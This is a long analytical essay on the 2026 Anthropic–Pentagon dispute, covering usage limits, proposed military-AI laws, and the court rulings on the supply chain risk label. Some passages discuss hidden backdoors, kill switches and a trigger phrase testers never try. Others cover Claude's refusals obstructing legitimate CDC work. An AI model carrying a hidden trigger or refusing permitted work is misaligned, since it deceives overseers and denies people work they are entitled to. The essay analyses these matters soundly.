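The Google and OpenAI employees concluded that, without public law, the restrictions developers impose are an essential protection, as Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*. However, a promise that the supplier cannot monitor offers modest protection. It would mainly influence officials who take their contracts seriously, or give a whistleblower a clear breach to point to.

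The company also chooses what the promise covers. The ACLU and CDT noted news reports that Anthropic had not objected to its tools being used on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which may include Americans' messages to foreigners under government surveillance. The two groups said this raised "important questions" about where Anthropic had drawn its line.

On the freedom-of-contract argument, a supplier's right to refuse is easiest to defend when the customer can go elsewhere, as the Pentagon did. But in that case, one supplier's refusal doesn't stop the surveillance unless every other capable supplier also refuses. Anthropic's supporters therefore can't fully rely on both the claim that its limits leave the Pentagon free to act and the claim that they restrain it.

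### Did the two threats contradict each other?

Hegseth threatened to exclude Anthropic or compel it to supply Claude. Amodei called these threats "inherently contradictory" because the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated Claude as essential to national security.

A product can be both useful and unreliable, and a buyer who depends on a supplier has more reason to worry about that supplier's intentions. Pentagon officials could therefore have valued Claude while distrusting Anthropic, and Anthropic's own brief contains evidence of both attitudes. Officials had described Claude as "far and away the best" model, while Emil Michael's memorandum justifying the designation called Anthropic a "hostile party".

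The two remedies are harder to reconcile. If the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would tamper with Claude, compelling the company to supply it would have left the military relying on people it suspected and given them a new grievance. Compulsion makes more sense for a supplier whose work the Pentagon trusts but whose terms it dislikes. Hegseth was willing to use either remedy, which suggests that the terms mattered more to him than any fear of sabotage, though he may simply have been naming every form of pressure he had. Anthropic argued in its brief that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's contract and done the damage later.

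### Who holds the companies to account?

The Pentagon makes the main objection to all four arguments, which is that nobody elected Amodei and a company with worse motives would have the same freedom. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power, which Fortune took as a veiled criticism of Anthropic. That criticism is unconvincing, since Anthropic had the same two limits when it worked with the Biden administration. But even if Anthropic has behaved well, the worry about companies in general remains.

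One reply is that a company that refuses can only withhold its own product. It cannot order a strike or forbid one carried out by other means. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". This reply works only while the military has other suppliers.

Openness is a better protection, because the customer reads a usage restriction before signing and can reject it. A company that asks for something outrageous will probably lose the sale. But a buyer may discover the limits that a developer trains into a model only when the model refuses a request. The case for letting providers set limits is therefore stronger for usage restrictions, like the two in this dispute, than for safeguards.

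Supporters also point out that the government is not always accountable. ACLU and CDT say that agencies classify their surveillance programmes, fail to notify the people they watch and ask courts to dismiss lawsuits because the plaintiffs can't prove they were watched. Voters can't punish officials for programmes they don't know about. But a company's contract does not make such programmes public either, and Anthropic's customers in the intelligence agencies work in the same secrecy.

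The Google and OpenAI employees avoided much of the objection by defending developers' restrictions only as a protection until public law exists. Elected lawmakers would remain free to replace the restrictions.

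## The case for leaving the limits to Congress

Some commentators think Congress should set these limits, instead of leaving them to a contract between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued this in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, a week before the two sides broke off. Rozenshtein accepts much of both other views, agreeing that a company may choose its customers and terms and that the military must control its own tools, since nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the Pentagon an F-35 and then tell it which missions to fly. Anthropic may therefore keep its limits, the Pentagon may buy elsewhere, and neither "gets to conscript the other". But Rozenshtein worries that the rules for military AI then depend on whoever happens to be chief executive and defence secretary.

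He prefers a statute because the government can respond to Anthropic's refusal by getting a model without the limits from another supplier, whereas a law binds the Pentagon whichever supplier it uses and whoever is president. He also thinks the choices are political. Reasonable people can disagree with both of Anthropic's limits, since autonomous weapons might sometimes reduce casualties and AI analysis of public information might reveal real threats. To test his readers' consistency, he imagines a later administration whose supplier, xAI, refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Many of Anthropic's supporters would want that administration to be free to drop xAI.

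Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, also asked whether Congress should set the limits. Lawfare pointed out that even Emil Michael's complaint about policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed" supports a role for lawmakers. The complaint gives less support to the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause, because Congress has passed so little on military uses of AI. Rozenshtein found some reporting requirements and governance structures, but no substantive rules on which uses are allowed. Most of what the clause permits therefore depends on gaps in the law.

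Congress can fill such gaps when it wants to. A section of the annual defence policy bill reserves a missile defence function for federal employees and the armed forces, according to Tech Policy Press. It appears to be a rejection of companies that hoped to own the planned Golden Dome shield and license it to the Pentagon. The bill does not cover similar arrangements for surveillance and targeting software.

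### What the law allows on autonomous weapons

No federal statute bans fully autonomous weapons. The main American limit is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over such a weapon's use of force.

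The requirement for "appropriate" human judgment is less strict than it seems. A 2018 government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon and the kind of warfare. Human judgment also doesn't mean manual control. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a Congressional Research Service example in which a person assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. Anthropic's restriction would have kept Claude from running such a weapon on its own.

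The directive still requires the Pentagon to test these weapons in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it, although the deputy secretary can waive this review for an "urgent military need". The directive covers only weapon systems, so it seems to leave out a model that ranks targets for an officer to approve, which is closer to what the military has reportedly done with AI in Iran.

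Because the directive is policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. The president can also order changes, and on 5 June 2026 Trump told Hegseth to update it within 90 days and review it every year. Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to keep it informed. Basumallik and colleagues list three duties from recent defence acts: the Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change, report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and notify the committees within 30 days of a waiver. None of these duties lets the committees stop a change. A supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" therefore accepts whatever the next version of the directive permits, subject to the law of war and any statute Congress passes.

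### What the law allows with purchased data

The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, and the police usually need a warrant to search someone's private records. Buying the records is different because the 1986 law on stored communications doesn't cover data brokers, and the *Carpenter* ruling concerned data that investigators had obtained from phone companies by court order. An agency that buys from a willing broker can argue that it forced nobody to hand over data and got only what an advertiser could buy.

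The Pentagon's own rules fill part of the gap. A 2016 manual for its intelligence agencies treats information that the public can buy as publicly available. The agencies may collect such information about Americans if they reasonably believe they need it for an authorised mission, but not solely to monitor speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects. Like the weapons directive, the manual is policy rather than statute. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop police and intelligence agencies from buying many such records without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it.

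These rules govern how an agency gets data more than what it may infer from the data afterwards. That mattered less when people had to draw those inferences, because few agencies could spare the staff to study people they had no reason to suspect. With a model, the same work takes much less staff time. Rozenshtein makes the same point about surveillance law. He writes that "lawful" "covers a lot more territory than it used to", since Congress wrote that law long before AI could monitor millions of people at once.

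### An example: profiling a city

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence office buys a year of phone location records for a city of 500,000 people. It asks a model to work out where each phone is at night, match the phone to a name, and list the owner's workplace, place of worship and regular companions. The office says it is looking for people in contact with a foreign spy service. If an analyst needed one working day for each resident, the job would take about 2,000 years of staff time, but many copies of a model could do it in parallel.

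Under existing law, the office could probably buy the records, since no statute clearly forbids it. Catching foreign spies is an authorised mission, but it may not need data on the whole city, and the department's own lawyers would be the first to judge whether it does. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days of location records counts as a search, and a resident could argue that a year of movements reveals far more. But the resident could sue only after finding out about the programme, which might never happen.

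The "all lawful uses" clause would add no protection, because the supplier would have no contractual ground for objecting if the department's lawyers approved the project. But the clause would follow any change in the law. If Congress banned this kind of profiling, every contract with that wording would immediately exclude it, without renegotiation.

Anthropic's restriction would forbid the project, because profiling a whole city is mass surveillance on any ordinary reading. A request about 40 named suspects would be harder to classify. Either way, Anthropic would have to trust the office to obey the contract. The office could also run the same job on another company's model.

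A new statute could close that last gap. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the Senate committee's draft defence bill would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The ban would seem to cover the city project, whichever model the office used.

### What Congress has proposed

Senators introduced several bills on military AI before the Senate Armed Services Committee drafted its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six of them. Tom Cotton is the only Republican among the senators who introduced them.

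| Bill | Introduced by | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Chris Coons, Jack Reed | Testing and certification of AI-enabled autonomous weapons, with categories based on how much human judgment each needs |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Adam Schiff | A named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements |
| AI Guardrails Act | Elissa Slotkin | Bans on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons, on AI surveillance of people in the United States, and on autonomous lethal force without appropriate human judgment |
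| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Kirsten Gillibrand | Audits and oversight of high-consequence military AI |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Mark Kelly | Operator training and retention of records on targeting decisions |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Mark Kelly, Tom Cotton | A study of how AI affects the skills and performance of military personnel |

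The committee approved its draft in June and drew on most or all of these proposals. Section 1647 would require commanders and operators to keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" and to be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" an attack, understand its context and ensure that it was legal. Section 1653 would order the Pentagon to write regulations preserving an accountable human chain of command. The draft also contains Slotkin's three bans, but it omits a provision of her bill that would have let the secretary waive the ban on autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances, if the weapon made no more errors than a human operator.

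Even so, the weapons ban is looser than Anthropic's. It covers lethal force used without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a flexible phrase it would move from the directive into statute. That would be a gain, because the Pentagon could no longer drop the requirement on its own. But a weapon that chose and attacked its own targets might still be legal if a commander understood the situation and could stop it. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes that the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Basumallik and colleagues add that the draft doesn't specify what happens to the directive's existing waiver process.

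The surveillance ban may be stricter than Anthropic's, since Bloomberg Law says it covers tracking individuals as well as whole populations. But Just Security describes it as a ban on "certain" domestic surveillance, so the exceptions would matter a good deal for the 40 suspects.

The House version, passed on 22 July, relies more on the Pentagon to write the rules. Section 1524, from Representative Sara Jacobs, would give the department a year to update its autonomous weapons policy. The update would have to cover AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, which would include the target-ranking models that the directive now seems not to cover. Another of Jacobs's provisions would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

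On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text based on the committee's draft and the House bill. The House released a version the same day, and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The summer drafts therefore show what lawmakers were willing to propose, but none of their AI limits was yet law. Basumallik and colleagues had warned in July that the final wording on autonomous weapons might differ substantially from both drafts.

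Lawmakers have been less willing to protect suppliers that refuse the Pentagon's terms. Representative Sam Liccardo proposed an amendment to the Defense Production Act that would have stopped federal agencies from blacklisting companies for refusing to deploy high-risk technology. It failed in committee 16 to 25, along party lines, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*.

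Other AI bills before Congress address whether a model is too dangerous to release. In December 2026 Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three proposals for a regulator in the Commerce Department, under which the government could block dangerous models. One is the FRONTIER Act, to which Representative Suhas Subramanyam hoped to add language on containing AI systems, as Kelley reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). These bills would not settle what the military may do with a model that passes every test, and such a model could still be used to profile the city.

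### Slow laws and secret uses

The Senate committee wrote its bans within four months of Hegseth's ultimatum, which is quick for Congress, but carrying out a law takes longer. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 gave the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models, and until January 2028 to assess the major systems it already uses. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their release. Slotkin (2026), who wrote one of the bills, said on 7 December that the first step was to "get our house in order in Washington". She wants a joint committee on AI with power to pass laws, like the one Congress created for nuclear energy in the 1940s.

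Until Congress acts, Rozenshtein would let the company refuse and the Pentagon go elsewhere, which is much the same result as the freedom-of-contract argument for Anthropic would produce. He thinks a law would also have prevented the threat of compelled access. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), he argues that Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had already set rules. That is plausible for surveillance, but Anthropic doubted that its model was reliable enough for weapons, and a statute permitting their use would not have made it more reliable.

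Old statutes cause trouble too, as the 1986 communications law shows. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a detailed law on autonomous weapons could expire after one or two years, forcing Congress to revisit it. But if Congress then deadlocked, the limits would disappear, and a Pentagon that disliked them would only have to wait. An expiry date makes more sense for technical testing rules than for a ban on profiling people who are not under suspicion, because the ban can describe the result it forbids without naming a technology. Weapons rules are harder to write this way because, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

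Secrecy is the most serious difficulty. Congress has tried to reduce it by requiring the Pentagon to give an unclassified explanation each time it waives the weapons directive, although details can go into a classified annex. The act that set this requirement also requires each intelligence agency to track the safety and accountability of its AI, according to Lawfare. Reports like these depend on agencies recognising and disclosing what matters. Congress renewed the law behind the National Security Agency's phone records programme more than once while the programme was running, and most Americans learned of the programme only from a leak.

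In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes that the executive get congressional approval before deploying advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Prior approval would be a stronger check than a report because the office in the example would have to explain its plan before profiling anyone. It would also be slower, and members of Congress would often have to judge classified systems without outside advice. The delay would be hard to accept for missile defence in wartime, but much easier to accept for a database of a city's residents.

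## Can refusing contract terms make a company a supply chain risk?

Long before Congress began drafting rules for military AI, it passed two laws that let the Pentagon exclude a dangerous supplier, and Hegseth used both against Anthropic. The usual concern is equipment with a hidden flaw that a hostile government can exploit. The government argued that a company that insists on limits and decides how its model behaves might one day make the model fail when soldiers needed it, though it never claimed to have found a hidden flaw in Claude. Whether that argument succeeds depends on a few words that differ between the two laws and on how much proof a court expects from the Pentagon.

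### The two definitions

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted the definition in Section 3252, and the D.C. Circuit quoted the one in Section 4713.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Acts that count | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
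| Effect on the technology | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" it | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" it, or the information on it |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security by reducing the risk, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute does not require one in advance | The agency must give notice and a chance to respond, but may delay both for an urgent security reason |
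| Reach | National security systems, and information technology bought to go into them | The agency's contracts for covered information technology, and subcontracts for the agency's work |

Under either law, the Pentagon can act on a risk before anybody sabotages anything. The laws differ mainly in who poses the risk and what that person might do. One covers the risk that an adversary may "subvert" a system, or undermine it. The other covers the risk that "any person", including a friendly supplier, may "manipulate" a system. "Manipulate" is more ambiguous because it can mean tampering with something or just handling it skilfully, and much of the Washington case depended on the meaning of that verb.

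Section 3252 applies to systems used for purposes such as intelligence, commanding forces or operating weapons. It does not cover equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally while doing a job. Section 4713 is not limited to national security systems, so it can cover more of the Pentagon's ordinary computing. But neither law lets the secretary tell a contractor what to buy for its civilian business.

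### Michael's memorandum

Emil Michael set out the government's reasons for the Section 3252 designation in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March 2026, three days after Hegseth announced the exclusion. Two other senior officials attached the memorandum to a joint recommendation, and Hegseth made his formal determination the next day. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no other rationale in the government's record.

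Michael wrote that the risk began as a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" and grew when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law. In his account, it grew further when the company claimed an approval role in operations and aired the dispute in the press, and when its leaders questioned a military use of Claude. These complaints are all about Anthropic's conduct rather than a technical weakness in Claude.

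Michael's technical fears in the memorandum were more general. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also warned of "drift", meaning the model might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He wrote that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors (secret ways into a system).

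Michael argued that by "embedding unreasonably restrictive terms", Anthropic was seeking "an operational veto", which met the definition of a supply chain risk. But a contract term doesn't alter a computer system, so his case that Anthropic's bargaining position created a risk of sabotage depended on the technical fears being sound. A company that cared a great deal about its limits might decide to enforce them itself if it could access the model. If Anthropic had no such access, the memorandum mostly described a supplier that the Pentagon found difficult to deal with.

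### What Anthropic could do to Claude

Eric Hamilton, a government lawyer, made the same connection at the San Francisco hearing in March. He said the worry was that Anthropic, "instead of merely raising concerns and pushing back", would manipulate the software, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. Anthropic's lawyer answered that the company could not turn off or change a model in military use, or see what the military did with it, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reported.

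The evidence for that answer came from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business. He also contradicted Michael's warning about drift, saying that an installed copy of Claude cannot degrade on its own.

Ramasamy also described how the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new model. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with baselines and human answers. Anthropic only responds to their feedback and requests.

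Ramasamy works for Anthropic and had a strong incentive to play down the danger. But the Pentagon, which had Claude on its own systems and was well placed to contradict him, offered no evidence against his account. Its lawyers even relied on his description of the testing. The Pentagon had also begun checking its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and it did not tell the court that it had found any.

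By the August ruling, the government had largely dropped the backdoor theory in San Francisco. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings a buyer cannot inspect. In May, Sharon Swingle had told the judges in Washington that Anthropic "has the technical capability to intervene" in the Pentagon's use of its AI, according to Law & Crime. Her claim is true of the next version of Claude, because Anthropic trains it, but the undisputed evidence shows that it is false of any copy the Pentagon had already installed.

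The remaining fear is about future versions of the model. Tests with sample prompts can cover only a small fraction of what people might ask, so a developer determined to hide a bad behaviour could tie it to a rare phrase that the testers never try. However, the government offered no evidence that its own tests would miss such a behaviour. The only reason it gave for thinking Anthropic was more likely than other developers to attempt this was that it no longer trusted the company.

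### The refusals and the questioned operation

The government offered two incidents as reasons for its distrust. In its San Francisco briefs, it repeatedly cited one of them, Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Judge Lin found no sign that the agency blamed the refusals on malice or even carelessness, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem.

The refusals therefore provide almost no evidence of future sabotage. They do show that Anthropic's training can interfere with legitimate government work, but that does not help the Pentagon under Section 3252, which requires an adversary and subversion. This interference matters much more under a law about "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and the D.C. Circuit relied on such refusals in its ruling.

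The other incident was an Anthropic executive's comment to a military software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation. Michael wrote that it raised "material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. But the company itself had put into the record press reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the January capture of Nicolás Maduro. Those reports are hard to reconcile with its claim that it held only routine technical discussions with its partners.

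The evidence doesn't show what the executive was worried about. Lin noted that it could have been the morality or legality of the operation, or whether Claude could do the work, and a customer ought to welcome a warning about Claude's ability. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use.

Michael also wrote that the existing contract "clearly permitted" the use. This partly helps his case, because a company that questions a permitted use may have objections beyond its two published limits. But his claim does not fit easily with the D.C. Circuit's description of a dispute over whether the contract's prohibitions barred the use. If the use was clearly allowed, the incident is weak evidence that those two prohibitions endangered operations.

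### Judge Lin's reading of Section 3252

Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She read the text as "directed at covert acts or hacks", but Anthropic had stated its position openly to the Pentagon and then to the public. The law's history supported this reading. In a 2010 report, a Senate committee said it was worried about counterfeit parts, malicious code and other defects that suppliers might introduce into military networks. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for carrying out the law described sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

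The government replied that an angry supplier might resort to sabotage if it lost the negotiation. Lin called this an "inferential leap". Many firms that sell information technology to the military could put something harmful in an update. She thought Anthropic differed from them only because it had asked questions and publicly explained why it refused the Pentagon's terms. If that made a company a potential adversary, the secretary could designate any supplier he found arrogant, and the requirement that an exclusion be "necessary" would be meaningless.

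The government also asked the court to defer to the Pentagon's judgment, because predicting supply chain risks is part of the Pentagon's expertise. Lin accepted that she owed it some deference, but held that even the greatest deference could not justify the designation, since the Pentagon had given no specific reason to expect secret sabotage.

The government's behaviour after the designation also counted against it. On 4 March, two days after the date on his memorandum, Michael told Amodei that they were close to a deal. In April Anthropic announced a programme to use Mythos, its new model, for defensive cybersecurity, and news outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the model. This doesn't prove that the fear of sabotage was unfounded, but the government didn't explain why it was working so closely with a company it claimed to see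 as a potential saboteur.

Section 3252 also requires the secretary to decide that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth stated the conclusion without giving reasons, and the six identical notices he sent to congressional committees discussed no alternatives. Lin inferred that he had never made the reasoned decision the law requires.

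The government tried to supply a reason in court, arguing that the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing powers would not keep Claude out of other contractors' products. Lin answered that Michael never mentioned this concern in his memorandum, and that purchasing rules already limit the use of risky subcontractors. The rule she gave as an example is a weak answer. It stops contractors from giving subcontracts worth more than $45,000 to companies suspended or barred from government work, and it exempts off-the-shelf commercial products. Anthropic was not suspended or barred in that way, and some versions of Claude might count as off-the-shelf. Her point about the memorandum is stronger, because courts ordinarily judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time.

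The Pentagon's regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the joint recommendation cited an analysis from the chief information officer. The government conceded that it had made procedural errors, and Lin held that they were serious enough to matter.

Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic was the easiest issue, because the government conceded that no statute authorised it. Its lawyers argued that he could not have meant the ban literally, since he had no power to impose it. Lin did not accept that the order's illegality was a reason for a court to ignore it. Hegseth had never withdrawn the order, and in March the government had refused to agree to a ruling against it. Contractors also had good reason to obey, since the Pentagon could quietly stop giving them work.

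Thayer objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". But Section 3252 applies only to adversaries, and that uncertainty does not make the supplier an adversary.

### Judge Katsas's reading of Section 4713

The statute that Judge Katsas interpreted, writing for himself and Judge Rao, did not contain the word "adversary". The majority also read the statute's verbs broadly. It defined "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief for Anthropic.

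With those meanings, the argument is that Anthropic, a legal person, manipulates the design of a product so as to deny some of its functions. It arranges Claude's design through training, and some of that training makes Claude decline tasks that users request. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

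The majority also used this reasoning to answer Anthropic's statement to the court that it had no backdoor or remote "kill switch". Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Lin had noted that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model. Both were right about the facts. The Pentagon can reject a version of Claude it dislikes, but it then has to keep using an older one while its rivals may be moving ahead.

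At the May hearing, both judges in the majority had seemed more concerned with unpredictability than with bad faith. Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government, but both descriptions apply equally to rival models.

The majority also found that milder measures would not be enough. It accepted that Hegseth wanted "a clean break" and did not want to examine every main contractor's every use of Claude, which would be slow and expensive. Cost and delay are relevant under the statute's wording, "reasonably available", but they are less persuasive here. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days for removing Claude and might have used some of that time to ask its contractors where they were using it.

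The majority gave the Pentagon greater deference because the case involved judgments about national security. It said the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

The text gives the majority some real support. Congress had already used "adversary" in the 2010 law and chose "any person" in 2018, which suggests it wanted wider coverage. "Maliciously" modifies only one of the listed acts, and Congress would hardly have needed the word if every act on the list already required malice.

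But the dictionary meaning of "manipulate" is too broad. Every software developer skilfully arranges its product, and every product has things it won't do. On this reading, nearly any AI supplier meets the definition. The only remaining limits are the findings that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, and the majority gave Hegseth the most latitude on those findings.

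The ruling also relies on two different kinds of restriction. The restrictions that had stopped Claude from performing tasks came from training, while the limits Anthropic refused to give up were only contractual. Giving them up would have left Anthropic just as able to shape the next version of Claude. The majority's best reply is that the refusal was evidence of how Anthropic might use that ability. That worry is reasonable, but it is a prediction about the company's motives, which the majority had said did not matter.

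### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought that Anthropic did not meet the definition. She read "manipulate" narrowly because of the neighbouring words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Reading these words together and with the law's history, she concluded that they describe "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means" by "nefarious actors". She therefore thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked.

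The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the D.C. Circuit case incorrectly states that Henderson believed Anthropic fell within the definition. The passages that CCIA and Bot Mutiny quote from her opinion show that she believed it did not, and she would have had little to dissent about otherwise.

Her reading is compatible with the words "any person". Those words define who can pose a risk, which could include an American company or a single disloyal employee, but not what the person must do to pose one. Someone who openly states a limit before the customer signs is not deceiving anyone, whatever their nationality.

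Henderson also objected to the consequences of the majority's reading. Under that reading, she wrote, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. The company that replaces Anthropic would then have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She had signalled this view in May, when she called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department" and said she saw no malice or sabotage, according to Courthouse News.

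The law's origins support her view. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words describe different threats. Judges who think only the enacted text counts give this kind of history less weight, so it may not persuade everyone on the full court.

If a supplier discloses a restriction beforehand, the Pentagon can test for the problem, plan around it or buy something else. This is a reply to a possible objection to Henderson, that an honest supplier can do as much damage as a dishonest one. For example, a model's refusal to identify an incoming missile endangers the people below whether or not the developer disclosed the restriction.

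### Three suppliers

None of the judges ruled on the cases below, so the answers are inferences from their reasoning.

| Supplier | Section 3252, as Lin read it | Section 4713, as the majority read it | Section 4713, as Henderson read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly refuses contract terms but cannot change how its product behaves | Not a risk | Probably not a risk | Not a risk |
| Openly trains its model to refuse some tasks | Not a risk | A risk | Not a risk |
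| Hides a shutdown switch in its product | Probably a risk | A risk | A risk |

Suppose a company sells the Pentagon satellite photographs and forbids their use in planning air strikes. The photographs stay the same however the Pentagon uses them. The company has not arranged anything or denied any function, so even the majority's broad definition does not seem to cover it. If the Pentagon found the condition intolerable, it would have to respond with its ordinary purchasing powers.

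A company that sells a translation model trained to refuse instructions for making nerve gas is in a different position, because it has deliberately built the product not to perform a task. Under the majority's reading, that is manipulation even if the restriction is sensible, and the company is safe only if the secretary doesn't find exclusion necessary. Lin and Henderson would both ask whether the company had hidden the restriction. If a military chemist learned of it only when the model refused to help identify a poison, the company could still say that it had been careless, not deceptive.

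Anthropic resembles both of these companies. Its two disputed limits are like the condition on the photographs, but it also trains a model that refuses some requests. The majority's ruling makes most sense if the training brought Anthropic within the definition and the company's refusal to sign made the Pentagon care.

The hidden switch is the case that both laws most clearly address, because it is covert and lets the supplier disable a military system. The only doubt is whether an American company would count as an "adversary" under Section 3252 if, say, it meant to use the switch only against customers who didn't pay. Lin wrote that asking probing questions or bargaining stubbornly does not make a supplier a potential adversary. Secret actions still could, and a company that secretly prepares to shut down a weapons system would be a strong candidate.

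Under the majority's reading, the translation company and the company with the hidden switch fall into the same legal category. A law aimed at security risks can cover both, but other customers cannot tell from the label which kind of supplier they are dealing with.

### How far the rulings conflict

The two courts do not formally disagree about the definitions. The majority in Washington wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower wording of Section 3252, according to Bot Mutiny. It held that her decision did not control a case under the broader 2018 law. Section 3252 requires an adversary, while the 2018 law covers any person, so a company can fall under the 2018 law alone. This part of the difference between the rulings therefore comes from Congress's choice of words.

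The two courts also had somewhat different records. Lin reviewed a decision supported by Michael's memorandum and two declarations he wrote afterwards. In the Washington case, the Pentagon sent Anthropic a supplementary notice with its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to change his mind. The appeals court therefore had a fuller exchange to review, although the Pentagon's reasons still came largely from the same memorandum.

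Both statutes require the same finding about less intrusive measures, so different wording cannot explain why the courts disagreed on this point. Lin saw no evidence that Hegseth had considered any alternative. The majority accepted the difficulty of tracing Claude through every contractor's work as a reason for rejecting alternatives. Lin had refused to credit a similar argument because Michael never made it in his memorandum. The courts differed over how much of the reasoning the Pentagon must do itself. Lin's approach fits the requirement better, because a finding that nothing milder will work is a useful safeguard only if somebody has looked at the milder options first.

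They also drew different conclusions from Anthropic's power to train the next model. Lin treated it as something that every AI developer has, so it could not single out Anthropic. The majority treated it as a risk that the Pentagon could act on when a particular developer had refused its terms. (The courts disagreed about free speech and fair procedure as well, but those holdings rest on the Constitution and not on either definition.)

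If the full D.C. Circuit adopts Henderson's reading, most of the difference between the two definitions will disappear, at least for suppliers that state their limits openly. If the majority's reading stands, the Pentagon will have little reason to use Section 3252 against an American AI company again, because Section 4713 would let it exclude the company from more Pentagon work without having to show that anyone was an adversary.

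## Did the exclusion punish speech or deny a fair hearing?

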